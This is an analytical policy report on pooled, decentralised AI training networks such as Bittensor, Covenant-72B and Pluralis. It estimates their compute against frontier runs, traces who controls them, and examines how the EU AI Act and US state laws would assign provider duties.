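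Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers until one fits a rule, and the first miner to find one receives new coins. This involves no floating-point operations, so Long compares electricity use instead. He calculates that mining used about 150 terawatt-hours in 2022, an average of 17 gigawatts, while Meta's 350,000 chips would draw 0.24 gigawatts at full power. By that measure, the miners, with no company in charge, had assembled about 70 times as much hardware as Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips.

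Epoch AI makes the same comparison in money. It values the Bitcoin network's equipment and sites at about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI data centre, compared with 17 by Long's measure. One such site could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a run, which is still frontier scale.

The two answers differ because mining machines are cheap relative to the power they draw. Epoch AI's valuation uses a mining company's figures of about $2 billion per gigawatt, including the buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that AI equipment costs about 15 times as much. Money is the better measure here because a network has to persuade people to buy or lend chips, and electricity is a small part of their cost. Long's figure for Meta is also old. Single AI sites now reach a gigawatt. If the world's stock of AI chips drew power at the same rate as H100 servers, it would use about 20 gigawatts,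 slightly more than Bitcoin did in 2022.

Bitcoin mining machines cannot train language models because their chips can do only one calculation, which training does not use. Bitcoin is therefore evidence that a payment scheme can persuade strangers to buy specialised hardware, but a training network would have to start again with different hardware.

It would also have to compete with the rental market for chips, which Bitcoin never did. A Bitcoin mining chip has no other use, so its owner will run it whenever the coins are worth more than the electricity. The owner of an AI chip can rent it out instead. Cruz gives mid-2026 prices of $1.25 an hour for an A100, an older data-centre chip, and about $50 an hour for the eight B200s that a Covenant-72B node needed. A network has to pay owners more than they could get from renting, or find owners whose chips would otherwise sit idle.

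Long recognises that contributors need an expected return and proposes to pay them with shares in the finished model. A Bitcoin miner can sell new coins the same day, but a share in a model is worth something only if the run succeeds, the model attracts customers and nobody copies it. Some people would accept that risk for a promising model, as investors in start-ups do, and Long points out that owners of large data centres could join too. But paying contributors before the model earns anything requires financing, which established AI companies can get far more easily. Long also has a commercial interest in the proposal, since his company, Pluralis, builds such networks.

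Bittensor offers a more direct test than Bitcoin because it already pays people for AI work. The network issues 3,600 new coins a day, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), and divides them among 128 subnets, separate projects with their own tasks. In April 2026, the founder of Covenant AI sold about 37,000 coins for about $10.2 million, or $276 each. At that price, a day's new coins were worth roughly $1 million. Spending that much each day would rent about 830 nodes of the type used for Covenant-72B. If all of them worked as productively as the nodes in that run, they could do about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

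So even if Bittensor closed every other project and spent all the coins it issues on one model, it would end up close to the Folding@home figure. It could fund a larger run if the coin rose in value, which a successful run might cause. If confidence dropped, the coin would lose value and pay for less computing.

Epoch AI uses Folding@home and Bitcoin as rough lower and upper bounds, and estimates that pooled runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their present compute. It infers that the current rate of growth could last three to six years, but this does not follow from its own numbers. At 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Epoch AI appears to have instead used the fourfold rate at which the gap was closing. The correction strengthens Epoch AI's overall conclusion, because pooled runs would need five years to catch up and growth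 would stall well before then. Better and cheaper chips would raise both bounds over time, but they would also help frontier developers.

### What 2026 added

The year's most ambitious promise came from Bittensor's subnet 3, which had produced Covenant-72B. After Covenant AI left in April, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves relaunched the subnet as Teutonic. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, from TAO Daily, a site that supports the network, quotes him as promising to train a trillion-parameter model and describes earlier steps at 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* gave a date of mid-to-late May and a duration of about four weeks.

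A quick calculation would have shown that this was out of reach. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight, an ordinary model with a trillion weights needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At the average speed of the Covenant-72B run, training would take about 60 years.

By early May the plan had shrunk to 24 billion weights, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. The model released in August has 8.6 billion. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the release's accompanying page, describes a 70-day competition in which participants took the current best model, trained it further in any way they liked and submitted the result. A submission that predicted a sample of text measurably better than that model replaced it, which happened in 203 of 2,163 contests.

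The compute behind Teutonic-I is unknown, because participants chose their own data and hardware and did not have to report how much text they used. The successive winners seem unlikely to have matched Covenant-72B's total compute, because they would have had to train on about 9 trillion tokens, nine times as fast as the whole Pluralis network. The competition also pools computing power less effectively than averaging does, since the network throws away the work of every losing entry.

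Teutonic's next model is to have 110 billion weights. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, by greyAll, describes an untrained version whose weights are still random. The model uses only about 7.3 billion of its weights for each token, so training it takes about a tenth as much compute per token as training Covenant-72B did. It would need 11 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's total training compute.

Gensyn, another token-based network, opened to the public on 22 April 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz, Gensyn reported computing power equal to more than 5,000 H100s by the end of that day. If all of that power went to one model for 100 days at 30% of its rated speed, it would do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 27 times as much as Covenant-72B took. But Gensyn is a marketplace that matches many separate jobs with machines, so the figure measures the computing power for hire rather than the size of any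 run. It is also less than 2% of the computing power at the New Carlisle site.

Prime Intellect pooled machines for INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 but used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project. Epoch AI regards the success of that run as preparation for larger pooled ones. The run could equally count as evidence against them, since a company with as much experience of pooling as any chose a single cluster for it.

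Frontier training runs have kept growing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that The New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations. That is twice the estimate for Grok 4. At mid-2026 prices, renting the nodes whose updates entered Covenant-72B would have cost about $1.8 million. At the same cost per operation, a pooled run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would cost about $3.8 billion.

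| Run or scenario | Training compute (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | Completed |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | Completed |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Completed |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | Hypothetical |
| All of Bittensor's new coins for 100 days | 2.6 × 10^25 | Hypothetical |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Completed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10^27 | Completed |
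| AI site for the price of Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10^27 | Hypothetical |

If the earlier trend had continued, the largest pooled run would have reached about 10^25 FLOP by December 2026, but no pooled run with a published total has used even a tenth of that. Measured from Consilience 40B, the gap to the frontier has widened from about 800-fold to about 1,700-fold. If pooled runs returned to their old growth rate now, they would catch up with the frontier in about 2032.

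This is hard to reconcile with *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026), which describes decentralised networks as closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. The figures up to 2025 gave that claim some support. The Decentralization Research Center, which is also sympathetic to such projects, was more cautious in October 2026. After 36 interviews, it found that frontier-scale training remains concentrated, and argued that the alternatives do not need to match the frontier to be worthwhile.

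### What would change the estimate

A completed pooled run of 10^25 FLOP or more would be the clearest sign that the forecast is too low. It would put pooled training roughly back on its earlier trend and would also reach the EU's threshold. An authority should calculate the total from the amount of text processed and the weights used per token, not from the number of registered chips. One such run might be a subsidised demonstration. It would be stronger evidence if the network had paid its contributors market rates from customers' spending on the model, because that arrangement could grow without a rising coin price.

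A slump in demand for AI chips would also help pooled networks, since owners with no better use for their hardware would accept lower pay. There was no sign of one in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. If many chips did fall idle, most would probably be in the United States, where 72% of the world's AI compute has gone since 2022.

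Growth in frontier compute could also slow. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of that growth since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Without that contribution, frontier compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold. Pooled runs growing at their old rate would then catch up in under four years, though frontier developers could make up for the lost growth by using more chips.

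All these estimates are of compute, but an authority may care more about what a model can do. Teutonic-I has less than an eighth as many weights as Covenant-72B, yet it averaged 62.3% on 11 standard tests, compared with 57.6% for the larger model. Some of that lead may come from test questions in the training data, because Teutonic-I's release page lists neither the datasets nor any check for such questions. But better methods and data steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires. A pooled network could therefore produce a model that worries a regulator long before its training runs use as much compute as those at the frontier.

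## Finding who controls a network that claims no owner

Even if no one legally owns a network, somebody wrote its code and somebody holds the keys that change it. An authority can therefore look for control points, places where an identifiable party can change, exclude, pay for or stop something, without first deciding whether the network is truly decentralised. Bittensor, the blockchain that Covenant-72B ran on, is a good test case because its own documents describe who holds which keys, and in April 2026 two of its leading figures fell out in public over who really ran it.

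### Seven questions and where to look

A network that recruits strangers has to publish its software and its rules, so anyone can read most of the evidence.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Who can change the training code? | The code repository: who may approve changes, and whether nodes install updates automatically |
| Who picks the data and architecture? | Technical reports, configuration files, and the account that hosts the training data |
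| Who scores contributors and shuts them out? | The scoring code, terms of service, admission servers, and the stake behind each validator |
| Who sets token payments? | The network's documentation and the blockchain's record of new coins |
| Who holds the upgrade keys? | The blockchain account with administrator rights, and filings that show who employs its holders |
| Who hosts the weights? | Account names on model-hosting sites and storage addresses in the code |
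| Who funds the work? | Company filings, investors' announcements, and transfers between known wallets |

A wallet address or username is not enough, because the authority needs a person or company it can send a letter to. The name won't be on the blockchain, but it can often be found through exchanges, hosting companies or the project's own announcements. The authority can also gauge how much control a party has by considering what would happen if that party suddenly disappeared. Someone who holds the only upgrade key has a great deal of control, while a storage company that contributors could replace in an afternoon has less than its position suggests.

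### The answers for Covenant-72B

Covenant AI decided how the model would be built. It chose the architecture and the training text, split the text into pieces, and stored them online for contributors to download. It also controlled the recipe during the run and changed the learning rate twice. The second time, Lidin and colleagues cut the size of each round's shared correction by 35%. A node that ignored that change would have drifted away from the shared model and failed the validator's checks, so contributors had to accept it or leave.

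The validator used Gauntlet's scores to decide whose updates entered the model, and in the 2025 design the validator with the most stake published the list. Stake is worth tracing because anyone with enough TAO, Bittensor's coin, can in effect appoint the scorer by placing it behind a validator they favour. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer who founded Bittensor in 2019 according to Fortune (2025), proposed to do this when Covenant AI left. In an interview reported in TAO Daily's *I'm Not Upset or Afraid*, he said he hoped to find former members of Covenant AI's team and move stake to their keys so they could run the validation.

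A network-wide rule determines how much each subnet is paid, and validators' scores determine how that money is divided within the subnet. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* describes how the network-wide rule has changed. Until February 2025, the 64 validators with the most stake set each subnet's share. Each subnet then got its own token, whose price determined the subnet's share. Since November 2025, the share has depended on a moving average, over about 87 days, of the TAO people move into a subnet minus the TAO they take out. Whoever owns a subnet's registration key also collects 18% of its payments.

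Upgrades to the blockchain's software require an administrator's right called sudo. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, a body called the Triumvirate holds this right through three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation, which created the network. Coin holders have no vote on the blockchain. In its roadmap, Bittensor calls the project "operationally centralized".

Two ordinary companies, Cloudflare and the model-hosting site Hugging Face, held the files. During training, each contributor uploaded files to its own Cloudflare account and gave the others access. Covenant AI published the finished weights on Hugging Face.

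The money came mostly from new coins, but Steeves helped too. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that, according to another subnet's owner, known as Fish, Steeves built the first versions of two of Covenant AI's subnets, found developers, gave start-up funds, and handed over an owner key for free. kaijmorris writes in *Conviction* that Steeves also bought the company's places on the network. Fish sided with Steeves in the later quarrel, but part of his account has independent support, because Steeves co-wrote the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

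So a regulator worried about the model's training data or behaviour should have written to Covenant AI, and one that wanted to cut off the money should have written to the Opentensor Foundation. Other pooled runs are simpler:

| Run | Who set the code and design | Who admitted or excluded nodes | Who published or kept the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Validators, by score | Covenant AI, openly |
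| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect and partners | The organisers, by approved list | Prime Intellect, openly |
| Consilience 40B, on the Psyche network | Nous Research | The organisers, by approved list | The Psyche Foundation, openly |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | Pluralis's gatekeeper server | Pluralis, which saved every stage |
| Teutonic-I | Steeves and colleagues set the contest; entrants chose their own methods | Automatic contests between models | The account dendriteholdings, openly |

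A list of approved participants helps an authority because the organisers must know, at least roughly, whom they approved. Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I had no such list.

For Teutonic-I, the question about data is who chose the evaluation data, because each entrant chose their own training data. According to dendriteholdings, the contests scored models on a mixture of 12 datasets, which the organisers adjusted as the models improved. Whoever adjusted that mixture decided what counted as an improvement, and so strongly influenced what entrants trained their models to do.

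### The April 2026 dispute

Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, was an engineering manager at the Opentensor Foundation in 2024, according to kaijmorris. By early 2026 his company ran three subnets: Templar for pre-training, Basilica for renting out computing power, and Grail for fine-tuning. Covenant-72B made Templar famous and helped push up the price of TAO.

On 9 April Dare announced on X that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. He wrote that Bittensor had promised that no single entity controlled it, and added, "That promise is a lie." The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his allegation that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate and deployed changes whenever he chose. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing token sales to put pressure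 on the company.

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and to about $262 the next day, a 22% drop overall. Dare had meanwhile sold his subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million. Many in the community concluded that the statement was cover for cashing out.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports Steeves's reply of 10 April. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, using Bittensor's word for payments in new coins. He said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running and were destroying nearly all the rewards meant for contributors. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts in a channel, because, he said, Dare was removing honest criticism. Dare had closed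 his own channels, according to Steeves, who said he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure meant.

On payments, the two men may well have been describing the same event. Steeves could reduce Covenant AI's income without a switch, because under the rule in force since November, any sale of a subnet's tokens lowers that subnet's share. Any holder can sell, but few hold enough to change the share much. Gaspar found that in more than a third of subnets, the 20 largest holders accounted for most of a week's trading. Steeves was one of Templar's largest holders. It is hard to say how much his sales cost the company. He called them small, and a long moving average would dampen the effect of any one sale, but Fish put them at about 5% of Steeves's tokens.

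Steeves's explanation for selling is only partly convincing. Gaspar reports that on 16 April, 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of contributors' rewards, so Covenant AI's subnets were not unusual in doing so. Steeves also said they had stopped running, which would be a better reason to sell if true.

Steeves did not answer the charge that he controlled the Triumvirate. Bittensor's documents partly confirm it, since one foundation holds all three keys and coin holders cannot outvote it. They do not show that Steeves personally directs the other keyholders, though kaijmorris describes him as the foundation's chief executive. The foundation can also change the payment rule, which weakens Steeves's claim that he had no more privilege than an ordinary coin holder. Gaspar, who declares a financial interest in Bittensor's popularity, thinks Steeves dispelled many of the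 allegations and questions Dare's motives because an AI apparently wrote Dare's statement. But neither Dare's motives nor who drafted the statement affects whether the charge about the keys is true.

How the subnets restarted is better evidence about control than either man's statement. BlockEden.xyz reports that community miners restarted all three from open code without a central operator, and argues that this supports Bittensor's claim to be decentralised. In TAO Daily's more detailed and quite different account of Templar, Steeves replaced it within four days with Teutonic, which has a new mechanism he designed. He also said that he had written Templar's original mechanism. Teutonic-I came out in August, and its technical report lists Steeves as first author.

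Dare still held Templar's owner key when the subnet relaunched. Steeves warned people not to buy the subnet's token because Dare could still drain the money. However, Dare could not stop Steeves from starting a new training scheme on the same subnet. The key entitled Dare to income, but the people who wrote the code and ran the validators now controlled the training. An authority that looked only at the registered owner would have contacted someone who could not control it.

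The episode shows that a pooled network can outlive the company that made it famous, but not that it can do without its founder, because he led the rescue. A better test would be whether the network could recover from the failure of a similarly important subnet without help from Steeves or the foundation.

### Voting with tokens

Many blockchain projects propose to replace founders with a system of one vote per coin. A group that governs itself this way through software is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), and its legal status matters mainly for liability. Because votes are tied to coins, a few large holders can outvote thousands of small ones. Most small holders also have little reason to study each proposal, and if they don't vote, the large holders need even fewer coins to win.

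Bittensor has no turnout to measure because it has removed its voting body from the software. An earlier version of Bittensor's *Governance* from December 2024 describes a Senate of the validators with the most backing. A proposal needed approval from more than half of the Senate, but only the Triumvirate could draft it and put it into effect.

The foundation has designed a replacement, which was not yet in force in August 2026. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, up to 20 appointed people may submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members must approve them. A review body of up to 32 members then has 24 to 48 hours to object. Half of its seats go to the largest stakeholders and half to the owners of the highest-priced subnets. The proposal takes effect automatically unless at least 51% vote against it. With all 32 seats filled, 17 members would have to object within two days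 to block a proposal, and not voting has the same effect as voting yes.

One of those seats might go to a company that regulators already know. Gaspar reports that the crypto exchange Kraken is the second-largest validator by TAO in Bittensor's general staking pool, presumably because it stakes coins for its customers. If Kraken qualified, it would vote with their coins, and an authority could find it far more easily than the owner of an anonymous wallet.

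On 1 May 2026, the general pool held 49.6% of all TAO, while subnets held only 21.3%. TAO Daily's *Bittensor isn't going anywhere. Neither is Const* ranks Steeves's public wallet second on the network, with about 279,000 TAO. That is only about 2.5% of the roughly 11 million coins issued by then, but it could be decisive in a single subnet.

Bittensor has come closest to a real token vote in its individual subnets, through the lock-up rule that followed Dare's exit. Steeves explained the rule on a community call covered in TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers*. People who lock up a subnet's tokens behind a candidate earn that candidate a score called conviction, and the leading candidate can take the subnet from its owner. The rule was to apply first to Covenant AI's three former subnets. Steeves said he would lock all his Templar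 tokens and hand the subnet to a team drawn from its miners.

Bittensor's *Conviction locks* gives the rule in its later form, with an invented subnet as an example. The subnet must be at least a year old, and the challenger needs more conviction than anyone else and more than 18% of the eligible tokens. Of the example's 8 million tokens, 2 million do not count because the network owns them or has destroyed them. The threshold is therefore 18% of 6 million, or 1.08 million. A challenger who permanently locks m tokens has this much conviction after t days:

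conviction = m × (1 − e^(−t/43))

With 1.2 million tokens locked, the challenger passes the threshold after about 100 days. The owner's locked tokens count in full at once, so an owner who notices in time can resist by locking more. But if the owner and the other holders do nothing, a challenger with a fifth of the eligible tokens wins. Bittensor's central governance can change the 43-day setting.

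Listeners on the call worried that a rich buyer could seize a subnet to sabotage it. Steeves answered that the attacker's locked tokens would lose value as other holders sold, and that validators could refuse to cooperate. The loss in token value would deter an investor, but not someone willing to lose money to control or ruin a model.

Few people locked tokens at first. On 30 May, taooutsider counted 16 active lockers across 14 subnets and found that the code for transferring ownership was still switched off, though Bittensor's guide now describes the transfer as automatic. On 31 May, Steeves locked the tokens in his public wallet indefinitely. This makes a sudden exit like Dare's much harder for him, but it also gives him conviction in dozens of subnets, so a rule that Bittensor introduced to restrain subnet owners may strengthen its founder.

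### Shares in a model that nobody can copy

Long, the founder of Pluralis, wants people to earn ownership through work instead of buying it. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) gives his aim as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the few companies that dominate AI. His later paper on the no-off problem sketches how such a competitor might operate. The network would check each contributor's calculations and issue credentials in proportion to the compute supplied. Running the model would require credentials, which contributors could use themselves or sell to customers. The model would stay split among the members' machines, and any change to it would require a collective decision.

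Long argues that this would prevent a single user from removing a model's safeguards, as anyone can with open weights. That would work only if the members wanted safeguards, and members who earn money from the model have a reason to approve whatever sells. Long concedes that contributors with more compute would have more influence. Holders can also sell their credentials, so ownership could become as concentrated as it is with ordinary coins, however widely the network spread it at first.

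The shares are worth little if one participant can copy the whole model. Long and colleagues address this by repeatedly changing the stages of a split model so that pieces from different times do not fit together. They estimate an attacker's chance of collecting a matching set as roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

where T is the number of changes, p the attacker's share of the nodes, R the number of copies of each stage, and S the number of stages. Take a network of 1,000 nodes with 32 stages and 30 copies of each, and an attacker who runs five nodes. Without the changes, the attacker could expect to see every stage after rejoining a few dozen times. With a change every 30 seconds for a year, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 120,000. The chance rises steeply with p, so the method depends on nobody secretly running a large share of the nodes.

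The overhead is small. Long and colleagues measured 3% more delay and 10% more memory use when running a model, and 1.6% more time in training.

Pluralis has built parts of this design, but neither of its published efforts meets Long's own definition. He requires that no person or group be able to extract a working model with less compute than it would take to train it from scratch. Tests by Long and colleagues did not rule out that an attacker could repair a mismatched copy with less compute than that, and Pluralis's machines saved every stage of Pluralis-8B.

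That second gap would be hard to close, because the method protects the model from participants who cannot choose their stages, so somebody, or software that somebody maintains, has to assign the stages. If Pluralis or a successor launches such a network, an authority should look first at who controls that assignment and who keeps the register of credentials.

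## Deciding who owes the duties in AI laws

Once an authority has found the people who control a pooled network, it still has to decide whether they meet a statute's definitions. AI laws put duties on a "provider" or a "developer", terms that suit a company better than a network. Most of the duties also apply only above a certain amount of training compute, so the authority has to add up the compute that scores of separate parties supplied.

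### The EU's AI Act

*Article 3* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, defines the provider of a general-purpose model as the person, public authority or "other body" that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the model is free, and regardless of who owns the chips. Someone who only lends a machine is therefore not the provider, but a coordinator who owns no machines can be.

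The European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is only indicative, so the rules exclude a model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech and cover an unusually versatile one below it.

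Training INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B took less than 10^23 FLOP each, while Covenant-72B took almost five times that amount. Teutonic-I would have passed that threshold after training on about 1.9 trillion tokens, but its total is unknown.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

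Many pooled networks would want the open-source exemption, which is not available for models with systemic risk. It removes the duties to document the model and appoint a representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because open weights reveal little about the training text. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. A token-paid network can meet these conditions, since it pays contributors and need not charge users, but a network of the kind Long proposes cannot, because it keeps the weights inside the network and sells access.

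The guidelines deal with pooled work only briefly. If a "collaborative or consortium" has a model developed for it by different people or organisations and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator. The provider could also be the collaborative or consortium itself, and the Commission will decide case by case. Most real pooled runs have had an obvious coordinator, so this covers them. The guidelines are less helpful where several groups share that role, since they do not explain how to choose between the groups or divide the duties.

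It can also be unclear when a pooled model reaches the market. Article 2 of the Act excludes research and development before that point, according to the copy in ETO Agora, a database of AI laws. A company can keep a half-trained model to itself until release, but anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run without approval and receive the current weights. A lawyer could therefore argue that the model was available months before its formal release. The Commission's opponents could reply that contributors received it for training, not for use or distribution.

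The Act also requires that the supply take place "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that hopes to profit from a free model probably meets that test. Hobbyists who publish a model and earn nothing from it may not meet it, in which case nobody has placed the model on the market and it has no provider. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, but it reads its examples in light of the Act's definitions.

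### Counting the work of many machines

EU law applies its 10^25 threshold to all the compute that went into a model, even when many owners supplied it. Where a developer merges or averages separately trained weights, the European Commission adds together the compute that went into each set. Covenant-72B's total therefore includes the compute from every node whose updates the validator accepted.

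Rejected work is harder to classify, and the validator in that run rejected almost a third of the updates. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights, which excludes the rejected updates. For the systemic-risk threshold, it counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which might include them. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer who generates 100 samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the 100 to find the ten. Choosing the best updates is similar. But the Commission excludes failed experiments in generating data when the developer discards the results.

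Counting the rejected updates would raise Covenant-72B's total compute by 44%, to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That makes no legal difference at its size. But at the same rejection rate, a run with 7 × 10^24 FLOP of accepted work would just cross the systemic-risk threshold if the rejected updates were counted.

In INTELLECT-2, which was trained with pooled reinforcement learning, four-fifths of the compute went into generating attempts at problems. If these attempts count as synthetic data, which seems likely, the model's compute total must include the compute used to generate them, even for the attempts Prime Intellect threw away. The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, so a network that published all its attempts could apparently leave out the compute that produced them.

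The Commission accepts any reasonable method of estimating training compute with a margin of error of up to 30%. Developers may track the use of their chips or calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of training text. In a pooled network, the calculation is much easier than tracking because nobody sees how hard each machine worked. The uncertainty of about 10% in Covenant-72B's token count is well within the margin.

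### The provider of Covenant-72B

Covenant AI would almost certainly be the provider of Covenant-72B. It directed the run and published the weights, and the model bears its name. The contributors supplied work but did not release the model. The Opentensor Foundation held the keys to the blockchain that paid them, but it did not release the model under its own name. Hugging Face only hosted the files, and by the Commission's reading, a developer that uploads a model to another company's repository remains the provider. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor in April 2026 does not change this, because the duties follow from releasing the model.

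Since the weights are open and the compute is far below 10^25 FLOP, Covenant AI would mainly owe the copyright policy and the training summary. It could describe the text it selected and distributed, but Gauntlet left room for contributors to train on extra data, so perhaps nobody knows everything the model was trained on. Covenant AI would have to disclose that uncertainty for the summary to be honest.

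According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission enforces the duties with fines from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small company, the maximum is therefore €15 million, many times the roughly $1.8 million it would have cost to rent Covenant-72B's chips.

The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model. Under *Article 93* (European Commission edition, July 2026), it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, providers who refuse access for an evaluation face fines. All these powers depend on having a provider to address, though if the weights are open, the Commission can download the model and test it without anyone's help.

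### California, New York and Congress

American state laws set a much higher threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. Covenant-72B used about a 200th of that. A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute.

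SB 53 does not define "person" and has no wording about groups that act in concert, so a court would have to use California's general law to decide whether an unincorporated network counts. The court might not need to decide this, because the word "initiated" could cover whoever launched the run. That person must also have "used" the compute, or intend to use it, which is less obvious when strangers supply it. But a court would surely find that AI companies use the rented chips they routinely train on, and it could reason the same way about an organiser who directs contributed machines.

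The reference to intention could also cover organisers with very ambitious plans. Teutonic's promised trillion-weight model would have needed about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who had started that run and intended to finish it might have become a frontier developer on the first day, even if the plan was unrealistic.

The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Affiliates are people or companies under common control, so the incomes of independent contributors are not added together. Even if a court treated all of Bittensor as one developer and its new coins as revenue, a year's coins at April's price of $276 would be worth about $360 million. The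 price would have to average more than $380 for their value to exceed $500 million.

A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report on each new model, provide a way for people to contact it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A network that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had little revenue would therefore have these duties but face no civil penalty for ignoring them.

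New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it closely tracks California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act uses the same revenue test as California's law and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

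The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. One contributor's machine in Brooklyn might therefore be enough to bring a large pooled training run under the Act. The state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already licenses cryptocurrency businesses, so it may be better prepared than most regulators for a network that pays contributors in tokens.

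At the end of March 2026, Cooley still described the states as acting in the absence of federal legislation. But an executive order of 11 December 2025 tells agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Federal law could therefore override the state rules before any pooled training run is large enough to test them.

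### A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with no company behind it

Suppose a pooled network uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, about what Folding@home could have done in 100 days at its peak speed. At Covenant-72B's cost per operation, renting that much compute would cost about $75 million. Programmers using pseudonyms wrote the code, members vote on changes, and several accounts publish the finished weights at the same time.

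The AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, so the open-source exemption does not apply. A provider might rebut the presumption by showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, since the largest frontier training run with a public compute estimate used about 50 times as much. Safety measures would not rebut it, because the European Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as a reason to reclassify the model.

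The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will cross the threshold. The Act's preamble assumes that developers allocate compute in advance and so know the total before training ends. Developers using an open network may not know the total, because the network's size depends on who joins. If this run lasted 100 days at a steady pace, it would cross the threshold on day 50, and the notice would be due by day 64.

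No company exists to send that notice. The Commission may be able to treat the whole network as a provider, given the phrase "other body" in the Act and its own view that a collaborative can be one. Somebody would still have to receive the letters and pay the fines. The Commission would do better to look for a coordinator among the people who launched the run, could change its code or controlled the accounts that released the model. The more evenly they shared those roles, the weaker its case against any one of them would be.

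The Commission can classify a model without the provider's cooperation. If nobody reports a model above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can still designate it, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or impact. In that case, the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision, so they may never begin if nobody can find the provider.

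The organisers might also argue that their work was not commercial, so they had not placed the model on the market. Volunteers could make that argument more easily than people who held tokens and expected the model to raise the tokens' price.

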